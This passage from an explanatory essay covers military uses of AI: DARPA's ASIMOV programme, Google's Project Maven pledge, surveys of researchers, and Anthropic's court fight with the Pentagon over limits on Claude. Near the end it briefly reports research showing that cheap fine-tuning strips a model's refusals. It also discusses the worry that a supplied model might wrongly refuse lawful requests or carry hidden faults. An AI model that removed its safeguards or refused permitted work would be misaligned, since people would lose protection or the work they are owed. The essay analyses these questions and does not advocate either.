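DARPA's web page for its ASIMOV programme defines military operational values as the principles that guide military personnel during operations, and describes following the commander's intent as a key part of the work. ASIMOV's standard for what is acceptable is therefore broader than one medic's profile, but it still comes from the military.

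DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts that December. Kitware and the weapons makers Lockheed Martin, RTX and Saab each won one. The University of New South Wales won another and shares the work with researchers in the United States, according to Arizona State University's *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025). The New Republic reported that DARPA had budgeted $5 million for the programme, with $22 million to follow in 2025.

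A philosopher from a rejected team complained to the magazine that DARPA was paying RTX, formerly Raytheon, to work out the ethics of weapons that RTX would make. This is a serious conflict of interest, because a company that helps design a test can favour measures on which its own products do well. DARPA has said the work will be public and that it intends to let anyone test and use the resulting tools. Outsiders could then look for such bias, if the agency publishes enough detail.

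Peter Asaro, a philosopher and long-standing critic of autonomous weapons, made a more basic objection, arguing that ethics is not quantitative and that people develop moral character by making poor decisions and learning from them. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor and visiting scholar at DARPA, responded to such doubts by saying that the agency was not assuming a computer could capture ethics, and that it would be useful to show more definitively whether one can. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, admitted that "we don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible".

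By late 2026, ITM had produced much more than ASIMOV. Its researchers had released triage scenarios and open-source software, and Kitware counted 60 related publications by its own staff and university collaborators. That count doesn't measure how much other researchers used the work. Much of the borrowing was by ITM, whose voting method and survey test both built on research from outside the programme. DARPA chose to study triage decisions with no right answer, but the language models that made progress possible were mostly commercial.

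ITM's second phase began in April 2025 and extended the research to cybersecurity, where a defender may have to shut down a service to keep its data secret. If the phase kept to its planned 18 months, it ended in about October 2026, but DARPA does not appear to have published a final evaluation. DARPA's web page for ASIMOV lists no results, and no ASIMOV benchmark appears to be public. If the contractors conclude that nobody can build a useful benchmark, that would also answer Crootof's question, but other researchers could learn from that finding only if DARPA published it.

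## Limits on military use set by researchers and companies

ASIMOV's ethical standards for weapons come from the military, but people who build AI have tried to set their own terms for its military use. In 2018 Google's staff persuaded the company to give up a military contract. In 2026 Anthropic went to court after the Pentagon excluded it for keeping two limits on military use of its Claude models.

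### Project Maven and Google's pledge

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. The software was meant to identify objects such as vehicles and people in the footage. Google supplied technology and engineers, but many of its employees learned of this only in early 2018.

About 4,000 Google employees signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, which began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." About a dozen resigned. Google replied that the software only flagged images for people to review and was for non-offensive uses. The employees had already pointed out in their letter that once the military had the technology, it could easily use it for other purposes.

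In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew its Project Maven contract with the Pentagon. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, then published AI principles in which the company promised not to build weapons or other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, or surveillance technology that broke internationally accepted norms. Google said it would still work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

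This wording did not clearly exclude Maven. Software that labels a truck in a video leads to injury only if someone uses the label to choose a target, so Google could have argued that the software's principal purpose was analysis. Other companies continued the project after Google left, and in 2024 Palantir, a data-analysis company, won a contract worth up to $480 million for a Maven system.

In February 2025, Google revised its AI principles and removed the list of things it would not build. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but doesn't rule out weapons.

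*Time* magazine reported that about 200 people at Google DeepMind, roughly 5% of its staff, signed a letter in 2024 asking the company to drop military contracts. The 2018 signatures also came from about 5% of the workforce, so the size of the protests doesn't explain why only the earlier one succeeded. More likely, military customers had become more valuable and Google's competitors were already serving them. Google had written the pledge by itself and could withdraw it without anyone else's agreement.

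### What AI researchers say about military work

Protests show the opinions of people who feel strongly enough to join them. To find out what others thought, Catherine Aiken, Rebecca Kagan and Michael Page of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed 160 AI professionals in American industry. The title of their 2020 report, *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"*, indicates the range of opinion.

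Only about a quarter of the respondents felt negative about working on AI projects funded by the Defense Department. The rest were split fairly evenly between positive and neutral. The main attractions were interesting problems and unusual resources, and the main deterrent was discomfort with how the department would use the work. Respondents were more willing to do basic research or humanitarian projects than work meant for the battlefield.

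Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), and 524 people replied, a response rate of 17%. A majority strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but far fewer objected to work on military logistics.

Neither survey is precise. Even a random sample of 160 has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and the people who reply may not be typical. If 60% of respondents opposed some kind of work, but opponents were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, the true figure would be only 43%. The difference between the logistics and weapons figures is more reliable than either figure alone, because the same people answered both questions.

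Both surveys predate ChatGPT and may not reflect current opinion. The newer evidence comes from people who chose to state their views. In March 2026 a group of OpenAI and Google employees filed a court brief in support of Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The brief suggests that some people at rival companies shared Anthropic's concerns, but it can't show how many.

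Many respondents distinguished between paying for research and using it in battle. Stuart Russell made the same distinction when he campaigned against autonomous weapons and accepted a DARPA grant. The distinction is clear when a researcher chooses a project, but much less clear once the results are public. TAMER, for example, began with a student fellowship and a computer game, and Army scientists later adapted it for their own research.

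### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the military could use a special version, Claude Gov, to analyse foreign intelligence and even carry out offensive cyber operations. It could not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. With these limits in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

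That autumn the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary, ordered the department to put similar language into every contract for AI services.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each limit. He wrote that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. Better models could remove the reliability objection, but they would make the surveillance objection more serious because they could be used to monitor more people.

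Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to DW. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted him as calling the Pentagon's demand "a simple, common-sense request" that would keep Anthropic from jeopardising military operations.

If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed mainly about who should decide. They may also have disagreed about definitions, as Fortune (2026) suggested. For example, a weapon that selects its own targets after a commander approves the mission could involve a human and comply with the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but still be what Anthropic meant by autonomous warfare.

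Trust had also broken down over the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. According to press reports that Anthropic filed with the court, it had expressed unease to Palantir over how the operation used Anthropic's technology. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, wrote that the episode raised the question of whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Lin's order notes that, before the Pentagon took any action, Amodei told it that the company had no objection to the use of its technology in the operation.

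Michael also said that, at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders expected the military to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to either limit. He described this as a demand for an approval role in operations. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the two limits, and treated the remark as an offer to allow exceptions. But an officer who needs an exception during an attack would have reason to agree with Michael.

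### From ultimatum to exclusion

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until the afternoon of 27 February to accept the new terms. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He threatened to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk if it refused, or said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. Amodei called the two threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as dangerous and the other as essential.

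In his public refusal on 26 February, Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, "makes military decisions", and said that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. Anthropic's spokesperson told Fortune that the Pentagon's last offer, which arrived overnight, contained legal wording that would let the military disregard the safeguards "at will".

More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, which he accused of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next day Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract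 with the comment, "I think we are very close here."

Lin regarded that email as evidence that the Pentagon did not really believe Anthropic would sabotage its systems. The government's later conduct also suggests this, since White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, in April. Two days before the email, Michael had described Anthropic as a hostile company, which is hard to reconcile with the more charitable reading that he thought an agreement on terms would remove the risk.

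### How a model learns to refuse

Developers usually train models to refuse requests with the same methods that make them helpful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), if people prefer a refusal to an answer that explains how to make a nerve agent, the model earns more reward for refusing such requests. Anthropic also has AI systems compare answers using a written list of principles, a method it published in 2022. Both methods rely on somebody's judgement about which requests the model should refuse.

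That judgement may not suit every customer. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. A public health agency may well have good reasons to ask questions that would look alarming coming from a member of the public. Anthropic worked with the CDC and outside companies to make the model usable for the agency's work, and the court record contains no sign that the CDC was dissatisfied with the solution.

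The military might want a model changed in the same way for very different requests. Calling for an aligned model doesn't settle whose wishes should count, because the Pentagon considers it a failure when a model refuses a lawful order, while Anthropic considers it a failure when a model carries out an order it was trained to refuse.

The two disputed limits were terms of a contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them in Claude Gov. It could not see the military's prompts or the risk scores the system recorded for them, and the scores could not affect the model's behaviour. Training the model to refuse would also have been a poor substitute for the contract, because a model asked to match faces in photographs may have no information about whether they show foreign agents or American protesters.

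Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, argued that the Pentagon's demand would have forced Anthropic to create new models willing to take part in domestic surveillance and autonomous warfare. On this view, the demand was compelled speech, which the Supreme Court restricted in a 2023 case about a web designer who did not want to make wedding sites for same-sex couples. Lin's findings suggest that Anthropic could have signed the new terms without retraining any models. But if the next Claude had been trained to refuse such work, a contract allowing it would have been of little use to the Pentagon, and Özden's argument would be stronger.

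The government's account of the danger changed during the case. Michael first warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic showed, with uncontradicted evidence, that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the military had it. The government then argued that a future version might arrive with hidden faults.

Testing can reduce that risk but not remove it. If a new version wrongly refuses one relevant request in 1,000, a test of 500 such requests has about a 61% chance of finding no wrongful refusals (0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). This supports the Pentagon's concern about relying on a model that someone else trains, but the concern applies equally to every other supplier. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other model whose workings are opaque.

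A customer that can retrain a model may not need its maker's consent. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that training on ten carefully chosen examples, which cost less than 20 cents, could undo many of the refusals in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The Pentagon received Claude as a finished product and depended on Anthropic for new versions, so it had much more reason to want Anthropic's agreement.

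### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws. On 9 March, the company challenged one designation in a California court and the other in the appeals court in Washington, D.C. The California court temporarily blocked the designation before it on 26 March, according to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026). In April, the Washington court declined to suspend the other while it considered the case. The two courts then reached different final decisions.

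| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a procurement law for national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk it covers | An adversary who may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Any person who may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
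| Result | Anthropic won on most of its claims | The Pentagon won, 2–1 |

The judges in Washington said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. Their decision depended on the word "manipulate". According to Bot Mutiny, the majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the law concerns what the company does, not why. The majority observed that the Pentagon could not keep using systems "trapped in amber", and Anthropic shapes each new version through training. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations.

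This reading seems broad enough to cover ordinary safety training. A developer that openly trains a model to refuse certain requests is changing the model's design so that it won't perform some functions, which could count as manipulation whatever the reason. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law required deception or subversion and did not apply to a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes.

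On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

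No decision on that request appears to be public as of early December 2026. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that contractors stop all business with Anthropic.

### Whether refusing does any good

Supporters of military work often argue that if careful developers refuse it, less careful ones will do it. Maven continued without Google. When Anthropic refused, Elon Musk's xAI quickly agreed to supply its Grok model without restrictions, according to a column in Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication. OpenAI announced a deal for classified work within about a day of Hegseth's announcement.

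OpenAI said its deal included limits much like Anthropic's, along with a ban on high-stakes automated decisions. But according to the column, the published contract limited autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or the department's own policy required human control, and Hegseth can rewrite that policy. If that is right, Anthropic's refusal left the military with a supplier that had accepted weaker limits. Still, OpenAI evidently thought it needed to announce some limits, perhaps partly because of Anthropic's public stand.

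The argument also assumes that a replacement will be just as good. Hegseth's praise for Claude and his threat to force Anthropic to supply it suggest he thought it would be hard to replace. When a skilled supplier leaves, the military may have to wait longer or use a less capable product. Refusing can therefore have a real effect, but a partly harmful one if the less capable product also makes more mistakes about whom to attack.

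Opponents add that companies that take part lend legitimacy as well as skill, because a company known for its work on safety can make a military system look better tested than it is. Companies may also contribute without joining a military project. For example, the Army's COA-GPT drafts battle plans with a commercial OpenAI model, and until January 2024 OpenAI's published rules banned "military and warfare" uses.

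The Pentagon's best argument is democratic accountability, since voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off money for a weapon, but neither can dismiss the chief executive of an AI company. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) made a related practical point for the America First Policy Institute, a group close to the administration, arguing that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier the military depends on "reserves control over lawful military uses". A commander who has planned around a tool can't easily replace it halfway through a campaign.

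This is a strong reason to keep companies out of decisions about particular operations, which Amodei said he accepted. It is a weaker reason to treat what is lawful today as settled. Much of the current rule on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's own policy, which the White House has ordered it to revise. Congress could write limits into law, as the Senate's draft on autonomous weapons would begin to do. Democratic control would then come from legislation that binds the military and every supplier, so companies would not have to invent their own terms.

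A supplier may choose its customers whether or not its reasons are good. Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon move to another provider, and Lin agreed that the department was free to choose one. It is harder to say what the government may do to a company that refuses. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and "being designated a national security threat". The appeals court's majority saw the exclusion as a way for the Pentagon to completely end its relationship with a supplier whose terms it could not accept.

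### What a researcher can enforce after publication

A company that keeps control of a model can at least refuse to supply the next version. University researchers usually publish their methods, so they have much less to withhold. They can set limits on the funding they accept, what they publish, or how others use the results.

Refusing money is the easiest limit to enforce. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, has long declined military funding and has published his reasons. Anyone with other funding can do the same, and can stop accepting grants at any time. But refusing money controls only the researcher's own work. Army scientists planning command software could still draw on the 2017 OpenAI and DeepMind paper, which had no military sponsor.

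Researchers can also delay publication or leave out the trained model, the data or some of the details. In 2019, OpenAI held back the largest version of its GPT-2 language model for nine months. The delay gave it some time to study misuse, but other researchers were already building similar models. Researchers have to withhold material before they publish, because they cannot recall a paper that others have copied.

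Limits on use come closest to what most objectors want but are the hardest to enforce. A licence can forbid military use of a program's code or a trained model. Meta released its Llama models with such a ban, but Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had used one anyway. Meta could do little to stop them. That November, it changed its policy to let American defence agencies and their contractors use the models.

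Copyright covers the code but not the method, so an army can write its own version from the paper. TAMER's rule for sharing feedback among recent actions, for example, takes only a few lines of code. A patent covers the method, but the American government may use any patented invention without permission if it pays reasonable compensation. When a university keeps the patent on an invention that federal money helped to produce, the government normally receives a free licence. A researcher who accepts a DARPA grant therefore usually gives the military the right to use any resulting invention, even if the project had nothing to do with weapons.
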